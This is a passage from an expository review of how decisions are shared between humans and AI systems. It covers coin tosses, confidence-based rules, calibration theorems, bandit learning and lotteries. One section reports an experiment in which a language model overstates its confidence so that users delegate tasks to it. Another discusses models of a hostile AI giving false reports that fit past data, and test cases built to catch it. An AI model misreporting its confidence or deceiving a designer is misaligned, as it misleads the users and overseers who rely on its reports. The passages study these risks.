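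The clinicians fell behind for different reasons in the two studies. In the MRI study, they settled 248 of 507 disagreements correctly (48.9%), about the same as a coin toss. In the bleeding study, they did slightly better than a coin on disagreements, with 786 of 1,510 correct, but they lost ground on cases where they and the AI had first agreed, overturning 53 right answers and correcting only four wrong ones. If they had kept all the agreed answers, they would have scored 78.8% and finished ahead of the coin.

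Complementarity failed in four studies, on MRI, ECG, bleeding potential and inflammatory lesions. Campagner and colleagues suggest a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less likely to correct its errors. Their counts seem to fit a simpler explanation better: clinicians held on to their own wrong answers. Clinicians kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, and 59% to 84% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right.

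*Beyond AI advice* reports similar behaviour across its ten datasets. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, the person adopted its answer in only 34% of cases. Tossing a fair coin would have raised that to half, but it would also have meant adopting half of the AI's wrong answers, which the clinicians mostly resisted. Their final decisions can therefore score about as well as a coin toss, or better, despite the many missed corrections.

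Of the seven studies, the ECG study comes closest to testing hard cases, since the clinicians' first answers were right only 59.3% of the time and the clinicians and the AI were both wrong on a fifth of the judgements. The clinicians resolved 55% of disagreements correctly, so their final accuracy was almost two percentage points higher than a coin toss would have achieved, though still lower than the AI's. A single study with a simulated AI is weak evidence about hard cases in general.

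In the X-ray, ulcerative colitis and colorectal studies, clinicians' final answers were more accurate than both their own first answers and the AI's, and they settled 86%, 58% and 69% of disagreements correctly. In the colorectal study, they also corrected 245 of the 1,371 cases that they and the AI had both first got wrong, which a coin toss between the two answers could not have done, but they overturned 173 correct answers on which they and the AI had agreed.

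### When the two can exchange more than answers

People can also reach an answer that neither they nor the AI first proposed. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI agents. On some questions, each team first gave its own answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then discussed what to submit. Teams reached the right answer in 5.5% of the cases where neither the humans nor the AI had it at first.

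*To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a theoretical example in which the machine sees one feature of a case and the human sees another. The expected accuracy is one half whatever rule picks the decider, so a coin toss is as good as any other rule. A predictor that uses both features does better.

As an extreme case, suppose there are two clues, each equally likely to be red or blue regardless of the other, and the right answer is "yes" if they match and "no" if they don't. The machine gets one clue and the human gets the other. Alone, each can only guess, but if they shared their clues, they would always be right.

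How much two parties can gain therefore depends on what they can tell each other. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues tested this with pairs of people in *Optimally interacting minds* (2010). Both members of a pair watched two very brief displays of striped patches, and each said which display contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the rest. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision.

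The researchers measured sensitivity, meaning how sharply someone's answers improve as the difference in contrast grows. They then compared four models of what the members of a pair might communicate. If s₁ and s₂ are the members' sensitivities, the models predict that the pair can reach at most:

- (s₁ + s₂)/2 if the members communicate only their choices, so that a disagreement is in effect settled by a coin flip;
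- the larger of s₁ and s₂ if they also learn from feedback which of them is more accurate, and follow that person;
- (s₁ + s₂)/√2 if they tell each other how confident they are on each trial;
- √(s₁² + s₂²) if they pass on the whole visual signal together with how reliable it is.

The table gives the four predictions when the better member's sensitivity is 1.

| Weaker member | Coin flip | Follow the better member | Share confidence | Share the full signal |
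|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.28 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.04 |

Sharing confidence always beats a coin toss by a factor of √2. It beats the more sensitive member alone only if the other is at least about 0.41 times as sensitive. The pair in the bottom row would do much better by sharing confidence than by tossing a coin, but better still by letting the more sensitive person decide.

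On hard displays, sharing confidence is expected to improve only modestly on a coin toss. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* states the confidence model in terms of the noise in each person's perception. For two equally sensitive people, sharing confidence divides that noise by √2. If neither is biased towards one display and each is right 75% of the time, the model predicts 83% for the pair, compared with 75% if they toss a coin. If each is right only 60% of the time, it predicts 64%, compared with 60% for a coin toss.

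In the first experiment, 15 pairs with similar sensitivities did better together than their better members did alone, which they could not have achieved by settling disagreements with a coin toss. Eleven further pairs also outperformed their better members without ever learning which answers were correct, so they didn't need feedback. In another experiment, 14 pairs could see each other's choices but could not discuss them, and the computer picked one member at random to settle each disagreement. These pairs did no better than their better members, even though they received feedback, so the benefit depended on discussion.

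Bahrami and colleagues also secretly added visual noise to some displays. When both members of a pair had the same amount of noise, talking still helped. When only one had it, the pairs showed no reliable gain over the better member, and most of those with a sensitivity ratio below 0.4 did worse. These results matched the confidence-sharing model.

These were small experiments on a single visual task, and both members of each pair were human. The gain also depends on confidence being a good guide to who is right. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes later studies by Koriat in which pairs kept relying on confidence even when it was misleading, and did worse together than alone. If the more confident person is usually wrong, tossing a coin would settle more disagreements correctly than following that person would.

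## Should the more confident of the two decide?

A coin toss ignores how sure the human and the machine are of their answers. The obvious alternative is to follow whichever is more confident, which *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) presents as the ideal way to divide decisions. The rule requires asking each party only one extra question and needs no history of past decisions. It also uses evidence about the case at hand, which any arbiter needs to outperform the better of the two.

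*As Confidence Aligns* adds that human and AI confidence are both often miscalibrated, and the confidence rules that Xu and colleagues tested gained at most four items in 952. Even if both parties are perfectly calibrated, following the one who is 80% confident over the one who is 75% confident can be a mistake.

### Nine cases

In this invented example, the human and the machine each state the probability that the right answer is "yes".

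| Cases | Right answer | Human | Machine | More confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | yes | 0.8 | 0.8 | yes (4 right) |
| 1 | no | 0.8 | 0.25 | yes (wrong) |
| 1 | no | 0.25 | 0.8 | yes (wrong) |
| 3 | yes on one, no on two | 0.25 | 0.25 | no (2 right) |

The human gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 on five cases, and "yes" is right on four of them. The human gives it 0.25 on the other four, and "yes" is right on one. So the human is calibrated, and by symmetry so is the machine.

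Each party alone gets seven of the nine cases right: the four in the first row, one of the two disagreements, and two of the last three. A probability of 0.25 for "yes" means 75% confidence in "no", so the party at 0.8 is more confident in both disagreements, and it is wrong both times. Letting the more confident party decide therefore gets six cases right, one fewer than either party alone. Tossing a coin on the two disagreements gets seven right on average. Averaging the two probabilities doesn't help, because the average is 0.525, which again means "yes".

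The human reports 0.8 confidence in five cases and is right in four of them, so the confidence is accurate. But the machine agrees with the human in those four cases and disagrees in the fifth, where the human is wrong. We therefore can't infer from a party's calibration how often it is right when the other party disagrees.

### Why no fixed rule is safe

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this problem is general. Any deterministic rule that turns the calibrated probabilities of two or more parties into a yes-or-no answer does worse than the least accurate party on some collection of cases, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party. This applies to following the more confident party, averaging and majority voting.

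The proof builds such a collection for any given rule. Suppose the rule sometimes overrules the machine, for instance by answering "yes" when the human gives 0.8 and the machine gives 0.25. With these numbers, the construction needs 16 cases:

- On three cases the right answer is "no", the human gives 0.8 and the machine gives 0.25.
- On twelve cases the right answer is "yes". The human can't distinguish them from the first three and gives 0.8 again, but the machine can, and is certain of "yes".
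- On one case the right answer is "yes". The machine can't distinguish it from the first three and gives 0.25, but the human is certain of "yes".

Both parties are calibrated, since "yes" is right on 12 of the 15 cases where the human gives it a probability of 0.8 and on one of the four where the machine gives it 0.25. The rule gets the first three cases wrong, so it scores at most 13. That is no better than the human, who also scores 13, and worse than the machine it overruled, which misses only the last case and scores 15.

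If the rule sometimes overrules the human too, there is a similar collection of cases on which it does worse than the human and no better than the machine. On an equal mix of the two collections, the rule does worse than both the human and the machine. For the rule that follows the more confident party, the second collection is the first with the roles swapped. Over the 32 cases, each party scores 28 and the rule scores 26.

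The exception is when a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because it is then right whatever the other party answers. One party could therefore decide by default, with the other overruling it only when certain. A probability of 0.95 isn't enough, because the few errors it allows might all occur in cases where the two disagree. This exception helps little on hard cases, where neither party has good grounds for certainty.

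The theorem concerns the number of right and wrong answers when there are two options. Peng and colleagues leave open whether it extends to more than two. They also note that averaging the probabilities keeps their squared error no higher than the worse party's. In the nine-case example, averaging lowers the total squared error from 1.55 to about 1.40, even though it results in one fewer correct decision.

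The theorem does not cover lotteries either, because it assumes a deterministic rule. A lottery with the same odds on every case averages the two parties' accuracies, so its expected score is never below the weaker party's or above the stronger's. This guarantee can fail if the odds depend on who is more confident. In the nine-case example, a lottery that gave the more confident party a 75% chance of deciding would average 6.5 right answers, fewer than either party alone. The guarantee is also worth little by itself, since always following the same party provides it too.

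### Questions that most people get wrong

Peng and colleagues show that bad collections of cases exist, but not how common they are. *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) measured how often the more confident of two people is right.

In Koriat's first study, 38 students each worked alone on the visual task that Bahrami and colleagues had used, and rated their confidence in every answer. Koriat rescaled the ratings so that everyone had the same average and spread, which stopped habitually confident people from dominating. He then matched people of similar accuracy into 19 pairs and took the more confident member's answer on each trial. Although the members never spoke to each other, this rule was more accurate than the better member in 18 of the 19 pairs. It also worked when 60 other students judged which of two European countries had the larger area or population.

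Koriat then reanalysed experiments that deliberately included many misleading questions, and separated the questions most people got right from those most people got wrong. The table combines these results with figures from Koriat's supplementary material. The coin column shows the average of the two members' scores. The better member is the one who scored higher on the whole task.

| Task | Better member | Fair coin | More confident | Less confident |
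|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual displays | 67.8% | 67.4% | 69.9% | 64.9% |
| Countries: area | 78.4% | 78.2% | 81.4% | 74.9% |
| Countries: population | 79.7% | 79.5% | 82.0% | 77.1% |
| Lines and shapes, most people right | 82.5% | 82.6% | 85.9% | 79.2% |
| Lines and shapes, most people wrong | 26.6% | 25.9% | 19.9% | 31.9% |
| General knowledge, most people right | 80.6% | 80.1% | 85.6% | 74.7% |
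| General knowledge, most people wrong | 23.1% | 22.9% | 19.2% | 26.5% |

Following the more confident person helped when most people were right and did worst when most were wrong. On the misleading lines and shapes, the less confident person was right 12 percentage points more often. The pattern was weaker on the misleading general-knowledge questions, where the more confident person did worse than the better member of the pair, but the difference was not statistically significant.

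Koriat's explanation is that people answer a question by recalling a few considerations, and feel confident when most of them favor the same answer. Because people draw on much the same considerations, confidence reflects an answer's popularity more than its truth. For example, many people have more associations with Sydney than with Canberra, so someone who says Sydney is the capital of Australia is likely to be surer than someone who correctly says Canberra.

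On lines and shapes, following confidence beat a coin flip by 3.3 points on questions most people got right and did 6.0 points worse on misleading ones, which most people got wrong. The gains and losses cancel out when about 36% of the questions are misleading. Most everyday collections probably contain fewer than that, and Koriat concludes that someone who can't tell the two kinds of question apart will generally benefit from following confidence. A collection of cases that people often get wrong could easily contain more.

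Following the less confident person would help only if the designer could recognise the misleading questions beforehand. Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist then at the University of Basel, raised this problem in The Psychologist, asking whether any cues reveal in advance that the crowd will get a question wrong. Koriat's experiments also paired only people, so they can't settle whether a language model's confidence would mislead in the same way. It might, because a model trained on human writing may share many popular misconceptions.

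### Learning how the two behave together

According to Peng and colleagues, combining predictions does work if the parties' predictions are independent or if the designer has data on how they vary together. In the nine-case example, a designer with such data would notice that "no" is right whenever one party gives 0.8 and the other 0.25. Answering "no" to both disagreements scores eight out of nine, better than either party.

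Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) used joint data in this way in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They distorted 1,200 photographs with four levels of visual noise. Then 145 people sorted the images into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers did the same task and gave every category a score.

Their statistical model assumes that each party has a hidden score for every category, and that the right category tends to score higher. The model uses pictures with known answers to estimate how strongly each party's scores point to the right category, how closely the two parties' scores rise and fall together, and how a person's hidden score turns into a rating. For a new picture, it uses both parties' answers and confidences to infer the most probable category. A confident answer counts for more, but how much more depends on which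 party gave it and how much its evidence overlaps with the other party's.

The researchers also removed parts of this information to see what each part contributed. The table gives the accuracy of the human-machine pairs, averaged over the five classifiers. The last row adds corrections for each party's typical errors in particular categories.

| Information used | Least distorted pictures | Most distorted pictures |
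|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Answers and human confidence | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| Answers and machine confidence | 92.5% | 70.7% |
| Answers and both confidences | 92.7% | 72.2% |
| The same, with category corrections | 93.3% | 74.8% |

Using both the human's and the AI's confidence added 3.2 points on the clearest pictures and 8.6 on the most distorted. So confidence can help most where both parties struggle, provided the system has learned to interpret it.

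Steyvers and colleagues also compared these human-machine pairs with pairs of people and pairs of machines. The mixed pairs beat both only when the human and the machine were about equally accurate, so combining answers is promising when the two are tied. The correlation between hidden scores was about 0.4 for a human and a machine, and roughly 0.7 for two people or two machines.

Their formula gives the strength of the combined evidence. If h and m are the strengths of the human's and the machine's evidence, and ρ is the correlation between their scores, it is

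√((h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²))

For equally strong parties, this simplifies to h × √(2/(1 + ρ)), which is greater than h whenever ρ is below 1. If there are two possible answers and each party alone is right 60% of the time, the formula predicts 64% for the pair when ρ is 0, about 62% when it is 0.4, and 60.5% when it is 0.8. These are upper limits because they assume the system has both parties' full scores, and a rating of low, medium or high gives it much less information.

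When one party is weaker, the gain disappears if the correlation ρ equals the ratio of the weaker party's strength to the stronger's. A person whose evidence is half as strong as the machine's adds nothing at a correlation of 0.5. At higher correlations, the weaker party becomes useful again because its score helps reveal the noise they share. A system could exploit this only with a good estimate of the correlation, which requires many cases that both parties have answered and whose correct answers are known. Known answers are scarcest for hard cases.

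### What makes a confidence score useful

A simpler method is to correct each party's confidence separately and follow whichever party then has the higher expected accuracy. In *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Li and Steyvers tested this on the same pictures with 4,000 pairs, made by matching people with 20 versions of the five classifiers. They found that results depend on discrimination (how reliably a party gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones) as well as on accuracy and calibration.

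A party that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence never helps anyone choose. The model's scores on Xu and colleagues' deception transcripts were similarly unhelpful. Li and Steyvers point out that designers can't easily improve discrimination without changing the model.

A less accurate machine can therefore be the better partner. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and equally confident in every answer. One machine is also right 60% of the time, and if we compare one of its right answers with one of its wrong ones, it is more confident in the right one 80% of the time. A second machine is right 65% of the time but is more confident in the right one only 60% of the time. By Li and Steyvers' formula, the person and the first machine together would be right about 71% of the time, and the person and the second machine about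 66%.

That calculation assumes the person is as accurate on cases where the machine is unsure as on other cases. In Xu and colleagues' data, human accuracy fell sharply on those cases, so the gain there would be smaller. Li and Steyvers also find that when human accuracy is low, the combined result depends mainly on the machine's accuracy, and discrimination matters less.

### Is there a limit beyond which confidence cannot help?

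Guo and colleagues claim to prove that once the correlation between the two parties' errors reaches a certain threshold, no rule based on answers and confidences can beat the better party. For two equally accurate parties who are right a little over half the time, they put the threshold at about 0.5. If they are right, such rules would not help in many hard cases.

Their argument, which they only sketch, doesn't seem to support this. In it, the gain ends when even the best rule settles no more disagreements correctly than the more accurate party does. Equally accurate parties are each right in exactly half of their disagreements, and according to the sketch, the best rule's success rate falls to one half only as the correlation approaches 1. They should therefore gain something at any lower correlation, as the formula of Steyvers and colleagues also implies. The paper's comment that higher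 accuracy makes complementarity harder also conflicts with its own formula, which gives a threshold that rises with accuracy.

In the model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), by contrast, a person who uses the AI's information optimally, allowing for how much of it she already has, never does worse with it than without it. Overlap only reduces the gain. Failures come from people misusing the information, for example by counting shared evidence twice.

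Guo and colleagues' data are more useful than their theorem. Among 4,000 human-machine pairs from the same picture experiment, the 2,153 below the threshold gained an average of 4.2 percentage points over their better member, while the 1,847 above it gained 0.3, which was not significantly different from zero. A gain that shrinks gradually as errors overlap more would produce the same pattern. Either way, a designer who finds that the human and the machine usually fail on the same cases should expect little from comparing their confidence.

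### When a machine gains by misstating its confidence

So far, both parties have reported their confidence honestly. But if the more confident party gets the case, a machine whose training or owner rewards it for being used has a reason to overstate its confidence. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies this incentive in a two-round game. In each round, a user either does a task herself, which takes effort but always succeeds, or pays an AI agent a smaller fee to attempt it. The agent knows its chance of success and reports high or low confidence. It collects the fee even if it fails.

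The researchers proved that honest reporting is not an equilibrium, meaning that an agent whose user expects honesty can gain by misreporting its confidence. If the user believes that every report is honest, she will attribute a failure after a high report to bad luck, so the agent loses nothing by overstating. The agent may also sometimes understate its confidence, because the user sees how well it performs only when she delegates, but this happens only if she thinks that honest agents are a minority.

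They then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success, so ignorance could not explain any misreporting. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail and on 98% of those it had been told it would probably complete. If the two kinds of task were equally common, more than a third of its high-confidence reports would be for tasks it would probably fail.

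The model also distorted its reports on real multiple-choice mathematics questions, where it had to estimate its own chances. When asked directly, outside the game, it reported an average confidence of 82% and was right on 73% of the questions. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 points to 19. Its average confidence was 28.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones outside the game, but only 13.9 points higher in it. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% in it.

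The loss of discrimination matters more than the inflated average, because a user who knows that the reports are inflated can discount them but can't recover a distinction the reports no longer make. Arghal and colleagues calculated that a trusting user would lose 68% of what she could have gained from delegating to an honest agent because of the model's reporting. About 71% of that loss would remain even if she fully understood the agent's behaviour.

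These experiments simulated the user with a formula that updated her beliefs by probability theory, so the results don't show how real people would respond. The game also differs from a hard case because the user always succeeds when she does the task herself. If she often failed too, she would lose less by wrongly delegating a case. But she would also expect the machine to fail more often even when it didn't overstate its confidence, which would probably make overstatement harder to detect. A lottery with fixed odds removes this incentive to overstate confidence, because the machine's report doesn't affect who decides.

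## What can random assignment do that a fixed rule cannot?

Choosing the decider at random is less accurate than always choosing the better party, so a designer needs some other reason to do it. One reason is to remove a machine's incentive to overstate its confidence. A more common reason is that the designer doesn't know which party is better, and the current way of assigning cases may never reveal it.

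### Finding out who is better

Suppose a clinic lets a machine choose between two treatments for every patient of a certain kind. After a thousand patients, the clinic has a good estimate of the machine's success rate but doesn't know how those patients would have done if a doctor had chosen. If the clinic wrongly assumed at the start that the doctor was worse, more data of this kind will never correct the mistake.

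Random assignment sends some patients to the human and some to the AI. When the draw ignores everything about the patient, the two groups differ only by chance, and the clinic can compare their results directly. The odds can also vary from case to case, as long as the designer records them. Suppose the human would be right on 80% of 100 easier cases and 40% of 100 harder ones, which is 60% overall. A lottery gives each easier case a 0.2 chance of going to the human and each harder case a 0.8 chance. The human receives 20 easier cases and 80 harder ones, and gets 16 and 32 of them right. That is only 48%, because most of the cases were harder. Dividing each count by its chance of assignment corrects for this, giving 16/0.2 + 32/0.8 = 120 right out of 200, or 60%. Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting. Under a fixed rule, some kinds of case never reach the human, so there are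 no results to weight.

Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, use similar weights on records of past human decisions. If doctors gave treatment B to a quarter of similar patients, a designer can estimate how a machine that always chose B would have done by counting each of those patients four times. This works only if nothing missing from the records affected both the doctors' choices and the results. If doctors reserved B for patients who looked frail, and the records omit frailty, B will seem worse than it is. Gao and colleagues note that data alone generally can't show whether the condition holds. They assume the human has no information beyond the records, since such information would break the condition. On a hard case, however, that information may be the best reason to ask the human. A lottery run by the designer doesn't need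 this assumption, because the designer knows that only chance picked the decider.

Past records help even less if people always made the same choice in the same circumstances, because the records then contain no examples of the alternative. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) proposes a variant of its method for experts who choose this way.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose one party is right on 55% of hard cases and the other on 60%. The designer wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. The number of cases each party must decide is about

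(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The two products measure how much each party's results vary by chance. The comparison needs about 3,060 cases across both parties. A system that meets 200 hard cases a year would take 15 years to collect them, and by then it would be using a different model and the human might have retired.

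An even lottery over 3,060 cases also produces about 77 fewer correct answers than always using the better party. Sending the weaker party only one case in ten would reduce the loss to about 43, but the experiment would need about 8,600 cases.

The designer does not need a lottery if they can record both parties' answers and later check them against the truth. This also takes fewer cases than a lottery, because both parties face the same ones. If their errors are independent, about 1,530 cases in total are enough. If exactly one party is right in only 20% of cases, about 620 are enough, because chance affects the comparison less.

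Recording the machine's answer on cases that the human decides usually takes little effort. Getting the human's answer on the machine's cases takes more, but the designer can ask for it on a random sample and let the machine's decision stand, so that chance determines which cases the human checks without changing who decides them.

This alternative fails when the outcome can be observed only after one of the possible decisions. Gao and colleagues give the examples of rearrest, which can happen only if a prisoner is released, and child maltreatment, which may be discovered only if someone investigates. If no one investigates because of the machine's advice, but the human would have advised an investigation, the designer can store both answers and still not know who was right. Letting the human decide a random share of such cases would reveal some of the missing outcomes.

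### Learning while deciding

A designer can also adjust the odds as results arrive. This is a *bandit* problem, in which the chooser repeatedly picks between options and sees only the result of the option taken. The usual measure of success is *regret*, which here is the number of right answers lost by not using the better party from the start.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) notes that, under standard assumptions, regret over T cases must grow in proportion to √T in the worst situations. The sample-size formula shows roughly why. Halving the gap between the parties quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it but only halves the loss on each case, so the total loss before detection doubles. When the gap is too small to detect within T cases, the loss per case is small too. The total loss is greatest when the gap is around 1/√T, where it is on the order of √T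 right answers. That is on the order of 100 answers (1%) for 10,000 cases and 10 answers (10%) for 100 cases, so learning loses a larger share of right answers when hard cases are rare.

*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) argues that a single reward cannot easily express both accuracy and the cost of consulting experts. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) include that cost by penalizing each expert review and the time that cases spend in the expert's queue. Their system receives a language model's confidence in an answer, then accepts the answer or defers the case to the expert. It must defer a case to find out whether the model was right.

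A system that relies on the raw average can get stuck. If the model's first few answers at some confidence level happen to be right, the system may start accepting every answer at that level without having any more checked. The algorithm of Saketos and colleagues instead uses the lowest accuracy that is reasonably consistent with the reviews so far. In a run of 50,000 queries, the formula counts 20 reviews that all found the model right as an accuracy of only 52%, and 100 such reviews as 88%. So the system keeps deferring while the model's accuracy is uncertain. A lottery would also keep the system learning, but this algorithm does so without random draws.

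The method assumes that the expert is always right. On a hard case, the expert may replace the machine's wrong answer with another wrong answer, and the system would then learn from a false label.

Learning is slower still when the machine advises a human who makes the decision. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) models this setting. The machine gives advice based on its own information, and the human combines that advice with private information and acts. Each has a list of possible decision rules, and they try to find the pair that works best together.

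If the human and the machine share all their information and know each other's lists of rules, they can keep regret below √(2TK ln(N₁N₂)), where T is the number of rounds, K is the number of possible actions, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of machine and human rules. If either condition fails, regret can be at least proportional to √(TN₁). Suppose the human follows one fixed rule and the machine's list grows from 10 rules to 1,000. The first bound rises by a factor of 1.7 and the second by a factor of 10. Normally, the machine can learn from a result about every rule that would have led to the same action. But if it can't predict how the human would have reacted to other advice, it learns only about the rule it used.

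In Bordt and von Luxburg's near-optimal method, the human picks the machine's rule at random, with a higher chance for rules that have done well. The human then divides the estimated loss by the chance of picking that rule, much as in the 200-case example. Assigning each whole case to either the human or the machine avoids the difficulty, because the machine's answer is the decision in any case it is assigned.

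### Staying within a limit

Suppose 50 hard cases all have the same score, and the human has time to review 30. The human has an estimated 60% chance of being right on each case, and the machine 50%. A fixed rule based only on the score must treat all 50 alike. Leaving them all with the machine gives 25 right answers on average, while sending them all to the human gives 30 right answers on average but exceeds the review limit. A lottery that sends each case to the human with a 60% chance gives 28 right answers on average and meets the limit on average.

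These cases are tied with one another for the human's time, but the human and the machine do not perform equally well on them. If they did, review would add nothing, and the designer should use the 30 reviews elsewhere.

The same problem occurs in statistical testing. The Neyman–Pearson lemma describes the test most likely to detect a real effect while keeping the rate of false alarms within a set limit. The test compares how probable the data are with and without the effect, and declares an effect when the ratio is above a threshold. If many possible results fall exactly on the threshold, declaring an effect for all of them may exceed the limit and declaring it for none may leave part of the limit unused, so the best test declares an effect for them with some probability between 0 and 1.

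Charusaie and Samadi (2024) extend the lemma to deferral in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*. Their optimal rule subtracts a penalty from each option's score according to how much of the limit that option uses, then chooses the option with the highest remaining score. With a single limit, the rule chooses at random only when scores are tied.

They also prove that finding the best rule without a lottery is NP-hard, so no known method solves every such problem quickly. The difficulty comes from packing. Suppose the human can review 30 cases from three groups, and the machine can't tell the cases within a group apart.

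| Group | Cases | Gain in accuracy from each review | Gain from reviewing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 points | 4.0 right answers |
| B | 18 | 15 points | 2.7 right answers |
| C | 12 | 14 points | 1.7 right answers |

A fixed rule must take whole groups. Taking group A leaves too little room for B or C, so the best choice is B and C together, which gains about 4.4 right answers but skips A, where review helps most. With a lottery, the designer can take all of A and draw 10 cases from B, for a gain of 5.5. When there are many groups, finding the best fixed rule may require searching a huge number of combinations. With a lottery, the designer fills the places starting with the groups where review helps most, and draws lots in the last group.

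Limits on unfairness work similarly. A designer might require that the shares of favourable decisions in two demographic groups differ by at most five percentage points. If the difference is two points when the human decides all the tied cases and eight when the machine does, assigning each tied case by an even lottery gives a difference of five points on average.

The lottery matters less in practice than the theorem implies. If each of the 50 cases has its own independent draw, more than 30 will go to the human about 45% of the time. Drawing exactly 30 of the 50 avoids this, but taking the first 30 to arrive would be just as accurate, provided the order of arrival has nothing to do with who is right. Real cases also nearly always differ in some way, such as by case number, and a fixed rule can use that difference to split them. If scores are fine-grained, few cases fall exactly on the threshold.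 Charusaie and Samadi's algorithm sets the lottery's probability to zero when the tied cases barely affect the limit. Their experiments, on predictions of reoffending and income, test the whole method and don't isolate the lottery's contribution.

### A machine whose aims are unknown

An AI might also be trying to make the outcome worse. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer who wants an AI's help in deciding whom to treat but doesn't know whether its aims match the designer's. The designer gains 1 for treating a patient who needs it, loses 1 for treating one who doesn't, and gets 0 for each patient left untreated.

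The designer knows from past data what share of patients need treatment, and chooses which further facts about the patients to show the AI. The AI reports how these facts relate to the need for treatment, and the designer treats every group in which, according to the report, at least half the patients need it. An AI that shares the designer's aims reports the truth, while a hostile one can lie only in ways that agree with the past data, because the designer would notice any other lie.

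Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and the designer shows the AI a fact that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this, and the designer gains an average of 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the groups are the same, but the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the false report matches the overall rate. The designer then treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and loses an average of 0.6 per patient.

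The designer can limit the damage by showing the AI only facts that apply to a small group. If a fact applies to 10% of patients, the AI can get at most those 10% treated. It can't persuade the designer to treat the other 90%, because at least half of them, or 45% of all patients, would have to need treatment, and the designer knows that only 40% do. The result then ranges from a loss of 0.1 to a gain of 0.1.

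In an appendix, Fudenberg and Liang ask whether the designer should toss a coin when the reported need is exactly one half, so that treating and not treating look equally good. They conclude that any such lottery is weakly dominated, because the designer can do at least as well in both the best and the worst case by choosing which facts to show the AI and always treating at a tie. The coin doesn't depend on the AI's aims, so it weakens a helpful AI along with a hostile one. If a tie could bring a gain or a loss of 0.1, a fair coin would halve each to 0.05. Showing a fact that picks out 5% of patients has the same effect.

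A hostile AI can often avoid the tie anyway. In the example with the two large groups, the AI reported a need of two-thirds, so a designer who tossed a coin only to break ties would never have tossed one.

The tie in this model is between treating and not treating, so the result doesn't directly cover a lottery between a human and a machine. Part of the reasoning still applies. Giving the machine a random half of the cases halves both the good and the harm it can do, and a fixed cap at half the cases does the same.

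Lotteries can be useful elsewhere in the model. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and the designer tosses a coin to choose between showing the fact that divides patients 40 to 60 and one that picks out just under 20%. On average, the best case is 0.3 and the worst is −0.4. Always showing a fact that picks out 30% has the same best case, but by Fudenberg and Liang's formula its worst case is −0.5. However, a designer who simply weighs the best case against the worst never needs the coin, because one of the two facts, shown every time, is at least as good as the mix. The average also doesn't protect anyone on a particular day, since half the time the coin exposes the designer to the full loss of 0.6.

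In all these examples, the lottery leaves the AI's aims and behaviour as they were. Uncertainty can change an AI's behaviour when the AI has something to lose. Fudenberg and Liang describe a proposal by Chen and colleagues (2024) to give an AI test cases that it can't distinguish from real ones. If there are enough tests and the AI remembers past ones imperfectly, a hostile AI either behaves well to avoid detection or eventually gives itself away. A lottery over who decides would deter a hostile AI only if someone also checked its answers and acted on what they found.

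### Failing the same people every time

A fixed rule can also concentrate its errors on particular people. Suppose 100 people each face four decisions. The machine is always right about 55 of them and always wrong about the other 45, perhaps because their records are unusual. The human has a 50% chance of being right on each decision, independently of the others, whoever the person is. The last column gives the expected number of people for whom all four decisions are wrong.

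| Decider | Wrong decisions out of 400 | People failed all four times |
|---|---|---|
| Always the machine | 180 | 45 |
| Fair coin for each decision | 190 | 14 |
| Always the human | 200 | 6 |

Tossing a coin adds ten errors but spares about 31 people from getting a wrong decision every time. The coin has to be tossed again for each decision, because a single toss per person would permanently assign about half of the 45 to the machine. The human's errors also have to fall on different people, because the coin would help none of the 45 if the human always got them wrong too.

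Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) make the fullest case for randomising on such grounds in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. They propose lotteries to choose who receives scarce goods such as jobs and medical treatment, not who makes the decision. They worry that many organisations now use the same software, and cite a report that more than 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, use the same vendor's automated hiring tools. If three employers rank candidates identically and each interviews the top quarter, 75% of candidates get no interview anywhere. If each instead picked its quarter by an independent lottery, 42% would get none.

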